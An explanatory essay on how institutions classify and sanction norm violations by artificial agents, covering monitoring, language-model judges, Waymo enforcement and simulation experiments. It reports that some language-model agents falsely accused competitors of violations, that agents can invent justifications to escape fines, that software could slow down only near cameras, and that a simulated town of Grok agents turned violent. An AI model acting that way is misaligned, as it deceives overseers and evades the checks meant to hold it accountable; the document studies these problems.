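Slavkovik and colleagues distinguish two sets of rules. The normative system, N, determines when norms apply, how to resolve conflicts and what counts as a violation. The enforcement policy, P, determines the sanctions and which arguments the institution accepts. In the taxi's city, the 50 km/h limit belongs to N, while the 100-euro fine and the waiver for emergencies belong to P.

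Because waived violations stay on record, the city can spot abuse. If one taxi company claims ten emergencies a year and another of the same size claims a thousand, the city can investigate.

Telling these kinds of disobedience apart also helps the city change the right rules. Protests against the limit are a reason to review N, while an owner who isn't deterred by the fine is a reason to review P. Raising the limit because a rich owner ignores it would be a mistake, since that owner would exceed any limit.

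### One speed, two reasons

Suppose a camera records a taxi at 62 km/h at 14:05. In one case, the taxi company says that the passenger was having a heart attack. In the other, the company had announced that morning that the speed limit was needlessly low, that its taxis would break it in protest, and that it would pay the fines.

| Step | Medical emergency | Protest |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Camera reading and the company's claim | Camera reading and the public statement |
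| Norms that apply | 50 km/h limit | 50 km/h limit |
| Violation? | yes | yes |
| Missing information | City asks the hospital for its records | City asks the company to confirm the statement |
| Check | Hospital admitted the passenger at 14:12 | Company published the statement before the trip |
| Waiver? | yes | no, because the company offers no justification |
| Type | justified exception | civil disobedience |
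| Response | violation on record, no fine | fine, and an entry in the protest record |

If the hospital had never heard of the passenger, the justification would fail. The case would fit none of the other descriptions either, so the city would classify it as direct disobedience and impose the fine. The protesting company would be in the same class if it refused to pay.

### Where the account is weak

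The treatment of exceptions combines two different ideas. In the comparison of types, an agent with a justification expects that the norm does not detach, but the procedure records a violation and waives the sanction. The agent's expectation and the institution's decision can differ without contradiction, but the difference may matter to the agent. A taxi that often carries patients could accumulate dozens of waived violations, and an insurer that counted violations would rate it as dangerous. In the original taxi example, the agent expects only that the city will void the fine, which fits the procedure better.

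Direct disobedience is the default class for violations that fit none of the other tests, so it includes much more than agents hoping to escape notice. A taxi whose passenger recovered on the way and went home may have no proof of an emergency. A protester who posts anonymously for fear of losing an account has not declared the act publicly. A car with an opaque driving model may be unable to explain why it sped. All three are classed with the taxi that was simply in a hurry. This default prevents agents from avoiding fines with stories that nobody can check, but it puts the burden of proof on the agents. It also misleads the city about why agents disobey. If half the cases of direct disobedience are really failed excuses, buying more cameras is the wrong response. A separate class for unresolved cases would help, even if the city fined those agents too.

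Agents can also invent reasons. Slavkovik and colleagues expect an agent to consider how the institution will classify each option when it weighs its reasons for disobeying, so an agent can prepare a false reason in advance. Checking rules out claims that the evidence contradicts, but a hospital record shows only that there was a patient, not that the taxi sped because of the patient. The rich owner's taxi, which always speeds, would have its sanction waived on a day it happened to carry a patient. A false justification benefits an agent most because it can remove the whole sanction, whereas a troll who pretends to be a protester is still sanctioned. The city should therefore put most of its checking effort into justifications, and then into excuses.

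An institution also needs to check statements from other agents. Ye and Steinhardt (2026) found in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* that some language-model agents falsely reported their competitors for violations.

Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They assume that the institution never makes mistakes, and they leave it to future work to give agents a way to contest its decisions. They also consider only one normative system at a time, so their account doesn't cover a taxi that crosses between two cities with different rules.

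Slavkovik and colleagues leave out whistleblowing, in which an agent discloses an organisation's private information to reveal a danger to the public. Like a protester, a whistleblower breaks a norm for the public's benefit, but sometimes does so anonymously and without wanting to change the privacy rule. The procedure would classify an anonymous whistleblower as directly disobedient unless the disclosure was justified under the enforcement policy. They consider the subject too specific to privacy for a general design, but it is an obvious problem for software agents that handle a company's files.

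Nobody has tested the procedure on real or simulated cases. Its designers argue that a toy implementation in a narrow domain would have taught them no more about its weaknesses than conceptual analysis did. That may be true of the software, but the procedure could be tested simply by giving several officials the same case files and seeing how often they chose the same type.

### What a monitor can see

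The assumption that the institution is infallible already fails at the second and third steps, where the city has to find out what happened and which norms applied. In *Monitoring norms*, Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith distinguish research on monitors that make errors from research on accurate monitors that observe only part of what happens. A well-calibrated speed camera is a monitor of the second kind, because it measures speed correctly but only on one stretch of road.

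Criado and Such (2015) showed in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* that a monitor can infer some of the actions it doesn't observe. In their simulation, robots move between offices through corridors, and a norm forbids them to enter an office that another robot occupies. Cameras cover only some corridors. An ordinary monitor checks only the movements on camera, but a better one can infer others. Suppose a robot starts in office E, and at the next step a camera films it leaving office A. The robot must have moved from E to A, and it broke the norm if another robot was in A when it set off.

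Criado and Such call such a violation "identified", because the monitor knows which forbidden action the robot took. A violation is "discovered" if the monitor knows only that the robot broke some norm, for example because every office it could have entered was occupied. In buildings with up to 500 offices, the two monitors detected these shares of all violations:

| Corridors with cameras | Ordinary monitor | Identified by reconstruction | Also discovered |
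|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| 40% | 31% | 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 55% | 71% | 10% |
| 80% | 78% | 91% | 4% |

A city could do something similar with two cameras a kilometre apart. If a taxi passes the second camera 50 seconds after the first, it averaged 72 km/h, so it must have been speeding even if it slowed down for both cameras. The method works because the monitor knows the layout and each action has a predictable effect. In a large building, searching every combination of hidden actions takes too long, so Criado and Such used an approximation.

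Sometimes a monitor observes the action but lacks the fact that makes it a violation. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an office assistant to share a folder with a new engineer. One file has a harmless title but is restricted to managers and human resources staff, and nothing the assistant can see indicates the restriction. Five language models each received 60 requests with hidden problems of this kind, and each committed the violation in 54 to 59 of them. These violations were unintentional because the models lacked the relevant facts.

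A checker that examined only the content of the models' actions correctly judged 68.8 percent of the test cases, some of which were harmless. Wu and Gong's checker, which also had a map of people, files and permissions, correctly judged 93.0 percent. Like the railway station program, it worked out what each action would lead to before allowing it. Wu and Gong built both the map and the test cases, so a company whose records are scattered or out of date should expect lower accuracy.

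### Language models as judges of violation

Institutions increasingly use language models to decide whether an agent broke a rule. The studies below test whether models can detect violations, but they don't test whether models can distinguish protest from trolling.

Models do well on short, simple cases. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) tested five models on 30 stories of about 100 words each, about norms such as knocking before entering a room, and on 30 comic strips of the same stories. The models correctly answered 95.3 percent of questions about the text and 83.6 percent of questions about the comics. They had the most trouble when a character punished bystanders for failing to punish a violator.

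Longer records are harder to judge. *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 318 simulated customer service conversations averaging about 17 turns. For each turn, the judge had to identify which guideline applied and whether the service agent had violated it. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 91 to 95 percent of violating turns, depending on the industry, but judged every turn correctly in only 49 to 57 percent of conversations.

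GPT-5's most common mistake was choosing the wrong guideline, which accounted for 57 percent of its errors on compliant turns and 70 percent on violating ones. In these cases, the judge failed at the step of detaching the norm, before it considered whether there was a violation. Yang and colleagues deliberately made the test difficult by keeping violations that another model had failed to notice.

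The judge's case file also needs a log of the agent's actions as well as the result. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into the records of a simulated support desk. Four kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged. A model that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34 and 76 percent of the runs with these faults, but it flagged the corresponding faultless runs equally often because what it read was identical. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every fault of those kinds and none of 100 faultless runs.

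Giving an AI judge the rules can make it too strict. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) studied airline and retail service agents that sometimes changed a customer's booking or order when the company's policy required them to refuse. Human reviewers found 11 such violations in a sample of 120 conversations. The strongest judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, missed six of them when it didn't have the policy document. With the document it caught all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the reviewers considered entirely correct.

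A simple program did better, catching all 11 violations and wrongly failing only two of the 55 correct conversations. It compared whether each task called for a database change with whether one took place. However, somebody has to specify in advance which tasks call for a change, and the program cannot tell whether a permitted change had the right content. For the taxi, a program can compare speed with the limit, and the city can save human or model judgement for questions such as whether an emergency was serious enough.

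In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) divided the work in a similar way. Programs checked 16 of a flight-booking agent's 20 rules, and a language model helped to judge the four that required interpretation, such as whether the customer had explicitly confirmed a booking. To find violations before real customers encountered them, they trained a small model to pose as a customer and look for them. It found violations of up to 60 percent of the rules, compared with 35 percent for a larger model not trained for the task. After comparing the checks with human labels, they also rescored the results without the language model's judgments, and the best figure fell to 55 percent.

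A verdict can also change with a rule's wording. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that rewriting a policy without changing its content reversed up to 9.1 percent of verdicts, beyond the judges' usual variation. Asking a judge twice does not reveal such problems. A small judge in Im's study gave the same verdict both times in 98 percent of conversations, yet it approved at least 10 of the 11 forbidden changes.

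People find these judgements difficult too. Im and a colleague read the same policy and conversations, but at first they agreed in only 65 percent of cases on whether the agent had complied. After they met to settle on a criterion, they agreed in 74 percent. An institution that replaced its language models with human reviewers would still need to let agents contest its decisions.

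## What a sanction is, and why it can matter when someone else bears it

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo robotaxi make an illegal U-turn. They pulled it over and found nobody at the wheel. The officers wrote no ticket, so the norm violation went unsanctioned. At the time, they could ticket only a human driver or operator for a moving violation (Newsday, 2025).

Violations go unsanctioned for other reasons too. A camera may miss a speeding taxi, or the city may waive the fine because the passenger was ill. Sanctions can also occur without violations. The city might misread a number plate and fine a taxi that was in its garage, or pay a bonus to a company whose taxis kept to the limit all year.

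### Anderson's definition of obligation

In the 1950s the American logician Alan Ross Anderson proposed to define obligation by what follows from failing to meet it. Let V be a sentence that means, roughly, "the sanction has been invoked" or "there is a liability to sanction". An act p is obligatory if not doing it necessarily brings about V:

O(p) = □(¬p → V)

Here □ means "necessarily" and → means "if ... then". Anderson added one assumption, that V is not inevitable (¬□V). The other statuses follow from the definition. An act is impermissible if doing it necessarily brings about V, and permissible if it is possible to do it without V.

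The definition also implies that obligations never conflict. Suppose p and ¬p were both obligatory. V would then follow whether or not the agent did p, so V would be inevitable, contrary to the assumption. For the same reason, nobody can be obliged to do the impossible.

If V means that somebody has imposed a punishment, the definition gives wrong results. The U-turn in San Bruno would not have been forbidden, because it brought no punishment. Because "necessarily" allows no exceptions, speeding would not be forbidden if even one taxi could speed undetected. Reading V as "liability to sanction" works better, since a taxi that speeds unseen is still liable to a fine. But this reading leaves out norms that carry no sanction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises the possibility that being "liable" to punishment just means that punishment is permissible, in which case the definition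 would explain obligation in terms of permission.

Logicians therefore came to read V as "some norm has been violated". Lokhorst (2006), in *Andersonian Deontic Logic, Propositional Quantification, and Mally*, proved that this reading is correct for most systems of this kind. He worked with the opposite of V, which earlier writers had read in many ways, including "the good thing" and "the law". Restated for V, the proof has two halves:

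1. Suppose V is false and p is obligatory. If p were false, V would be true, so p must be true. The same holds for every other obligation, so all obligations are fulfilled.
2. Suppose all obligations are fulfilled. One of them is that V be false, because "if V is not false, then V is true" holds necessarily. So V is false.

V is therefore true exactly when at least one obligation is unfulfilled, whether or not anyone responds. This makes the definition circular as an explanation of obligation, because it now mentions the violation of obligations, but doesn't affect its use in proofs. A program can also use V to record a violation and leave the sanction to separate rules.

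### Kinds of sanction

*Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems* (Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues) defines a sanction as a reaction to violation of a norm, or to compliance with it, that is meant mainly to promote compliance. This definition includes rewards but not every bad result of a violation. If a speeding taxi scrapes a kerb, the repair bill is not a sanction, because nobody imposed it to make the taxi slow down.

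A socio-technical system is one in which people and organisations deal with each other through technology. Nardin and colleagues use the example of an electricity market where households with solar panels buy and sell power through a broker. They sort sanctions along six dimensions, which apply equally well to taxis:

| Dimension | Possible values | Examples for a taxi company |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | punishment, reward, incapacitation, guidance, enablement | a fine; a bonus; a 30-day suspension; instructions for correcting a map; longer operating hours after a good year |
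| Issuer | formal or informal | a fine from the city; a bad review from a passenger |
| Locus (does the sender also receive it?) | self-directed or other-directed | the manager's own shame; a fine |
| Mode | direct or indirect | a fine; gossip that drives away later customers |
| Polarity | positive or negative | a bonus; a fine |
| Discernability | noticeable or unnoticeable | a fine; customers quietly switching to a rival |

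Incapacitation and regimentation both make a violation impossible, but incapacitation is temporary and responds to something the agent has done. Guidance and enablement matter for software because an agent may break a norm through lack of ability, and a fine does not help a taxi recognise a hidden sign.

Nardin and colleagues also separate the target of a sanction from its receiver. If Alice warns Bob that Carol is unreliable, Bob receives the message but Carol is the target, since she may lose Bob's business. However, none of the six dimensions in their classification records whether the target is the agent that broke the norm. When the city fines an owner for what a taxi did, the owner is both target and receiver, and the fine gets the same classification as a fine on a human driver. For artificial agents, a designer also needs to record who bears the sanction.

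### Who bears the cost

Slavkovik and colleagues gave sanctions in their examples partly to show that a sanction need not fall on the violating agent to matter. The costs are spread widely:

| Violation | Response | Bearer |
|---|---|---|
| A taxi speeds on an empty road | fine | not stated, but presumably the owner or maker |
| A household robot does not fetch a beer | complaint and refund claim | maker |
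| A taxi speeds in a medical emergency | the city voids the fine | nobody |
| A robot guide dog refuses to cross | none mentioned | nobody |
| Activists post banned images | ban from the platform | the users who posted |
| The platform keeps banning them | advertisers may leave | platform |
| A rich owner's car always speeds | fine | owner, who does not mind |

The banned users are the only ones penalized for their own violations. The platform's loss is unusual because it puts pressure on the institution that made the rule. Under Nardin and colleagues' definition, it is not a sanction for posting the images, since it does nothing to make users obey the ban. If the advertisers left to enforce a different norm, such as that platforms should not suppress health information, the loss could be a sanction under that norm.

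*Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a driverless Waymo that drove around San Francisco with a parking ticket stuck to its windshield. A taxi has no money to pay a fine, and today's driverless taxis don't respond to tickets, so the ticket can affect how the taxi parks only if it first affects someone or something else.

### From the bearer back to the agent

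A sanction that falls on someone else can change an agent's behaviour most directly when that person or company controls the agent. An owner who is tired of paying fines for a self-driving taxi can change its settings, ask the maker for an update or take it off the road. In late 2025 Waymo recalled software in its cars after Texas officials documented at least 19 occasions on which the cars illegally passed stopped school buses (Fortune, 2025). The company could rewrite the software, so the cars did not need to understand the complaints.

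The agent's own objective can also include the bearer's losses. If the taxi's software subtracts expected fines from fares when it compares plans, the threat of a fine can make the taxi slow down before anyone pays one. This changes the taxi's behavior sooner than a software update would, but the designers have to build it in, or training has to produce something equivalent.

A sanction can influence agents that have done nothing wrong. In the electricity market, a broker that sees another broker pay a penalty may improve its own controls. Some onlookers also learn from the sanction that the norm exists and that others take it seriously. Nardin and colleagues cite work by Giulia Andrighetto and Daniel Villatoro in which sanctions that conveyed this message promoted compliance better than sanctions that only imposed a cost. A rival taxi maker can learn from Waymo's recall in the same way,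 and somebody can put the lesson into the rival's software through an update or the training data.

Compensation matters even if nobody's behaviour changes. The owner of the household robot who claims a refund wants the money back, whether or not the next robot is better. A speeding fine is paid to the city, so an injured pedestrian needs a separate claim to be compensated. Under a 2018 British law, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim first, so the victim does not have to find out which company wrote the faulty code. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the maker.

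Finally, the bearer may be able to change the rule. If advertisers leave, the platform can lift its ban on the activists' images. The activists would then stop violating the norm without doing anything differently. An institution that designs a sanction to fall on itself, or on somebody with influence over it, should expect the sanction to create pressure to change the rule as well as the behaviour.

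### Adding the bearer to the cost test

The earlier test for an agent that cares only about money assumed that the agent felt the whole fine. If someone else pays, the agent speeds when

g > w × p × S

where g, p and S are the gain, the probability of detection and the fine, as before, and w is the weight that the agent gives to the bearer's loss. If w is 1, a euro lost by the bearer counts as much as a euro of gain. If w is 0, the agent ignores the loss altogether.

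Suppose g is 30 euros, p is 0.4 and S is 100 euros, so that the expected fine is 40 euros:

| w | Weighted expected fine | What the taxi does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 euros | keeps to the limit |
| 0.75 | 30 euros | breaks even |
| 0.5 | 20 euros | speeds |
| 0 | 0 euros | speeds |

At w = 0 the city cannot influence the taxi's choice by raising the fine or adding cameras, because both are multiplied by zero. A designer could build such a taxi by accident. If its software earns points for completed trips and the fines go to the company's accounts department, w is 0 even though the company dislikes paying.

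The company can still respond. Suppose the taxi speeds on 20 trips a day. It earns an extra 600 euros from speeding and receives eight fines on average, which cost 800 euros, so speeding loses the company 200 euros a day. If new software settings cost 5,000 euros, they pay for themselves in 25 days. More generally, changing the settings pays for itself if

n × (p × S − g) > C

where n is the number of speeding trips that the change would prevent and C is its cost. A company with 500 taxis that run the same software has more reason to act quickly, because one update may correct them all.

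If the city catches only one speeding trip in five, the fines come to 400 euros a day and speeding brings in 600, so the company has no financial reason to change anything. Setting w to 1 would not help either, since the expected fine of 20 euros per trip is less than the gain of 30. Fining the bearer can make up for an agent that ignores fines, but only if the expected fines exceed the gain from the violation.

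The company may also choose the wrong correction. It could set its taxis to obey every limit, or load the camera locations into their maps and have them slow down only there. The second option avoids the fines and keeps most of the gain from speeding. A regulator who wants slower driving on every street therefore has reason to examine the correction as well as collect the fine.

Researchers have to estimate w for an agent built on a language model, because nobody writes it into the agent. They do this by changing who bears a loss and observing whether the agent behaves differently.

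### Tickets for driverless cars

An officer can ticket a parked car even when it has no driver. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) reports that San Francisco issued Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and 17 July 2026, and that the company paid $957,008 in fines, or about $115 a ticket. The rate rose from about 11 tickets a day in 2025 to about 21 a day in 2026. A larger fleet could explain the rise, so it does not establish that individual cars parked worse, but the fines did not stop the violations.

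Since 1 July 2026, police in California have been able to give manufacturers of autonomous vehicles a "notice of noncompliance" for moving violations. Under California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer can tell the car's remote operator about the notice and leave it with the registration papers, or give it to a company representative at the scene. The manufacturer must then send the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer thinks the driving created a danger of injury and asks for priority review.

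The memo mentions no fine. A manufacturer that fails to pass on a notice may lose its permit to run driverless cars or have it restricted. For the violation itself, The Washington Times (2026) reports that the department investigates and decides what the manufacturer must correct, and that it may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit if the manufacturer cannot do so. In Nardin and colleagues' terms, the state starts with something close to guidance and moves to incapacitation, with no ordinary punishment in between.

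This choice suits a car that runs on centrally controlled software. A fine for each illegal U-turn would let the manufacturer decide whether a correction was worth the money, whereas a notice is a direct request for the correction. But the procedure relies on the manufacturer to hand over evidence against itself, which is presumably why the penalty for withholding a notice is so severe.

Waymo's trouble with construction zones illustrates a limit of any sanction. In May 2026 the company suspended freeway rides. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that it also recalled about 4,000 robotaxis after 13 incidents in which cars had driven past closure signs or into closed freeway work zones. The company later resumed the rides. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that on 5 November three of its cars entered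 another closure, on Highway 101, and that the next day one tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

California's freeway ban on Waymo took effect on 11 November. Waymo must prove its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency scenes before it can return to freeways (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Days after the ban became public, the company issued two more federal recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). They covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles and dealt with closed freeway lanes and cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

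Waymo had strong reasons to solve the problem after May, since it had already lost its freeway business once. The cost test assumes that the agent could comply if complying were in its interest. When the software misreads a construction zone, a larger S puts more pressure on the engineers but gives them no information about the fault. Until they find it, keeping the cars off the freeway protects road workers better than a fine does.

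### Liability for someone else's wrong

Courts made people pay for the acts of others long before software existed. Under vicarious liability, an employer must compensate anyone an employee wrongfully injures in the course of the job, even if the employer chose and supervised the employee carefully. The usual reasons are that the employer profits from the work, can organise it more safely and is better able to pay or insure. All three reasons apply to a company that runs driverless taxis.

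A company may also be liable for its own conduct, such as skipping a brake inspection, or for selling a defective product. Different parties can therefore be liable for the same accident: the operator for the missed inspection, the maker for the defect, and whoever counts as the taxi's "employer" for its bad driving.

Vicarious liability normally requires a wrongful act by the employee, such as careless driving, and it is unclear whether a program can be careless in the legal sense. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed in 2024 that the law treat AI programs as risky agents without intentions. Courts would judge the programs' behaviour by objective standards of reasonable care and hold the people and companies that design and use them responsible. A court could then decide a pedestrian's claim by looking at how the taxi drove, without having to decide whether it had disobeyed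 or malfunctioned.

An employer is also generally not liable for what employees do for their own purposes. A company could try to stretch this exception by arguing that an AI agent that ignored its instructions was no longer doing its job. If courts agreed, companies would escape liability in many cases of disobedience. But the law on human employees gives this argument little support. In an English case of 1862, a bus driver blocked a rival's bus against his employer's express orders. The employer was still liable because the driver was doing his job, though in a forbidden way. By the same reasoning, a taxi that speeds to finish a trip is still working for its owner.

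Legislators have mostly focused on makers and operators. The European Union's revised product liability directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for most driving offences while the car drives itself, and makes a licensed company answerable to regulators for how the car drives.

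Another option is to hold the agent itself liable. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, and many experts objected. To pay compensation, such a robot would need money or insurance of its own. If victims could claim only from that money or insurance, the owner could provide a small amount and avoid larger claims. Victims would then bear the rest of the loss, and the person best placed to change the robot would have less reason to do so.

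### Sanctions on a group

Nardin and colleagues' electricity market has an arrangement much like a collective sanction. Three neighbours, John, Joseph and Mary, each agree to sell at least 350 kilowatt-hours in one month. The broker pays 5 cents per kilowatt-hour if the group supplies at least 1,000, and 2 cents otherwise. Mary has not had her solar panels serviced as the manufacturer recommends, and they break down. If she supplies nothing and the others supply 350 each, John and Joseph each earn 7 dollars instead of 17.50.

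The two men have done nothing wrong, but they can suggest regular servicing to Mary, ask her for compensation, warn others about her or leave her out next time. The lower price encourages them to supervise her, which the broker could not easily do. The lower price would be pointless as well as unfair if they had no influence over her, or could not tell which of the three had failed.

Grounding a whole fleet because of a few cars has a different rationale. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same place, so evidence about one is evidence about the others. Waymo's recalls in November covered thousands of cars that had not entered a closed lane. This reason is much weaker for agents that share only an owner or a marketplace. A marketplace that banned every agent of one user because one of them cheated would be relying on the user to control their agents,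 as the broker relies on John and Joseph.

### Innocent, rich and absent owners

A person who buys a driverless taxi and cannot alter its software may reasonably object to paying for its speeding. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart treated why a society should have sanctions and who may be sanctioned as separate questions. Someone can accept that fines exist to reduce speeding and still hold that only wrongdoers should pay them. The objection is strongest against criminal penalties, because they imply blame. It is weaker against compensating an injured pedestrian, who did not choose the risk, because the owner chose to put the taxi on the road and keeps the fares.

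The owner may also be able to pass the cost on. When the energy provider in Nardin and colleagues' scenario cuts the supply through human error, customers can sue the broker, who also failed to deliver. The broker would like to switch providers, but no other in the region can supply enough, so it can only enforce its contract. An owner who depends on one maker for driving software is in a similar position. If the contract gives the owner no claim against the maker, the owner bears the fine but can neither correct the software nor replace it. California avoids this by sending its notices to the manufacturer.

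Other owners can afford to ignore fines. Waymo's parking tickets look like a routine expense, and the rich owner in Slavkovik and colleagues' example enjoys paying. An institution can respond by linking the fine to income, as the regulator in the electricity market does when it fines the provider 1 to 5 percent of monthly profit. It can also adjust the fine automatically. Henrique Lopes Cardoso and Eugénio Oliveira designed a system that raises fines when the number of violations exceeds a threshold and lowers them when the number falls below it. If San Francisco had used such a rule, Waymo's later tickets would have cost more than its earlier ones.

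Higher fines would still not bother an owner who pays them to show off, but suspending the car would, because the owner can't impress anyone with a car that has to stay in the garage. Before the city imposes harsher sanctions, it should check why the violations continue. If taxis park illegally because there is nowhere legal to let passengers out, more loading bays may do more good than higher fines.

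Sanctions that fall on someone other than the agent work worst when nobody who could bear them controls the agent. For example, someone may release an agent anonymously on a rented server, or a known owner may be unable to predict what the agent will do. The legal scholar Noam Kolt argued in 2025 that the usual ways of controlling human agents, which are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, may not work well on AI agents whose decisions are hard to interpret and made at great speed and scale.

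A marketplace can require anonymous agents to have an identified sponsor or pay a deposit before it admits them. It can also exclude agents with bad reputations, though this works only if they cannot return under a new name. Where the owner is known but cannot control the agent, the institution can still make the owner pay compensation. This does not make the agent better at following norms, but it may lead the owner not to deploy it or insurers not to cover it.

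## Experiments on whether sanctions change what AI agents do

A speeding fine may change the behavior of the taxi that receives it, other taxis that learn of it, both or neither. Researchers have begun to measure both effects in AI agents, almost always in simulations. Sanctions change what language models do in some of these simulations but not in others.

### Public sanctions among learning agents

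Drivers honk to complain about bad driving, but usually only people nearby hear it. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, imagined a shared database of these complaints. A self-driving car that could look up every honk in a city might learn the local driving customs without first breaking them.

The experiments used two simple video games and agents trained by reinforcement learning. In one game, agents eat and plant berries of three colours, and each colour grows faster the more of the field it occupies. The group does best if everyone plants the same colour, but half the agents prefer red, the other half prefer green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. Agents can punish one another with a "zapping" beam. One zap freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second soon afterwards removes it for another 25 steps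 and deducts 10 points from its score.

Each agent had a classifier, a small neural network that learned from every zap which behaviour the group punishes. The agent received a bonus for zapping when its classifier predicted disapproval and a penalty for zapping otherwise. Groups of these agents were more likely than ordinary learning agents to settle on one colour, and they collected more total reward even after subtracting the losses from punishment. The improvement came from changes in when and whom they zapped, since they didn't zap less often.

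A zap lowers the reward its recipient learns from, so it changes the recipient almost by design. Agents also learn from zaps that hit others, which train the classifier that guides their own punishing. In the second game, which involved cleaning up pollution, Vinitsky and colleagues also tried classifiers that learned only from the zaps each agent had witnessed. Groups with these classifiers did better than ordinary learning agents but not as well as groups with access to every sanction.

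Groups did not always enforce a good norm. Some settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred, probably because they happened to plant blue and punish other behaviour early on.

### Learning a hidden norm

Developers don't normally retrain a language model after each sanction. The model receives the sanction as text or an image, which can affect its next action only if the model draws the right conclusion from it. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models draw that conclusion.

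In each trial, a model controls a newcomer to a simulated public place, such as a café, and has two goals, for example to take a seat and then leave. One hidden norm applies to everybody there. The test's 50 norms are arbitrary, so a model can't guess them from what it knows about real cafés. One norm allows agents to leave only by the left door, another allows them to move only on even-numbered turns, and several require oddly shaped queues. An agent that breaks the norm gets a red cross that everyone can see for one step. If the newcomer breaks it, it also loses 20 points, as many as it earns for reaching both goals, so it has no reason to break a norm it knows.

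The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm, and it writes down its current belief at each step. At least one of the other agents ignores the norm, which gives the newcomer sanctions to observe. Li and colleagues then freeze the final belief and test the model in new scenes where the shortest route would break the norm. "Joint success" means reaching both goals without a single violation, while "task success" ignores violations and gives half credit for reaching one goal. In the familiar café, the results were:

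| Who controlled the newcomer | Joint success | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 90.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.3% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.3% | 38.3% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 99.7% |
| People (best result for each norm) | 88.0% | 100.0% |

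The models at the top of the table have stronger successors, which might do better. Claude Opus 5's joint success was only slightly lower, at 51.3 percent, in places the models had not seen before.

GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success roughly doubled when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its failures came from not having learned the norm. Fifty people each tried two norms from a set of 25, and Li and colleagues kept only the best result for each norm. The human figure therefore shows that people can solve the tasks, but not how well an average person would do.

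### Whose sanctions the models learned from

Li and colleagues used a language model to score how close each written belief was to the true norm. The newcomer's beliefs improved most after its own violations, less after it saw another agent's violation, and hardly at all after it watched others comply. In one trial, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents must keep their distance from anyone with a different shirt colour. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 moves that broke this imaginary rule, and none received a red cross. The model dropped the belief only after it was sanctioned itself. Most human participants, by contrast, said they had relied on watching others, either mainly or together with their own mistakes.

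Part of the difference may come from how the models received the evidence. According to Li and colleagues' description of the prompts, the text included a model's own sanctions, whereas other agents' sanctions appeared as red crosses in the picture. The models' memory also recorded whether the newcomer itself was sanctioned at each step. A fairer comparison would put both kinds of sanction into the text. However, the difference in format would not explain why the models learned so little from compliant behaviour, since the text did give the other agents' positions.

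Models learned a limited amount even from the sanctions they received themselves. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although the models kept breaking norms and being sanctioned. Some of the final beliefs also included rules that did not exist. In one trial, Claude Opus 5 correctly learned that the queue bends to the left, but it also invented areas to avoid and a required route to the exit. 43 percent of all the rules in its final beliefs were spurious. A taxi that learned this way might obey the speed limit but also avoid several streets it is allowed to use.

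Li and colleagues tried to train the skill directly in a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, using 33 norms for training and the other 17 for testing. The best training method raised the model's joint success from zero to 13.7 percent, but the model still hardly revised its beliefs after seeing other agents' sanctions.

They also trained ordinary reinforcement learning agents from scratch, for a million steps per norm. Without penalties for violations and collisions, one type of agent completed every task in the familiar café but usually broke the norm. With the penalties, its task success fell to 10.7 percent, its joint success rose only from 6.7 to 8.0 percent, and it spent more than half its time waiting. The sanctions changed its behavior mostly by discouraging it from doing anything.

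### A town with one persistent offender

Agents in NormGym break norms because they do not know them. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) instead studied agents that knew what counted as a crime, in *Guardrails Between Agents*. They rebuilt Emergence World, a simulated town whose original version had turned violent when a Grok model ran the inhabitants, and used a newer Grok model for all ten agents. The agents can work, talk, vote, punch, intimidate or rob one another, and set fire to buildings.

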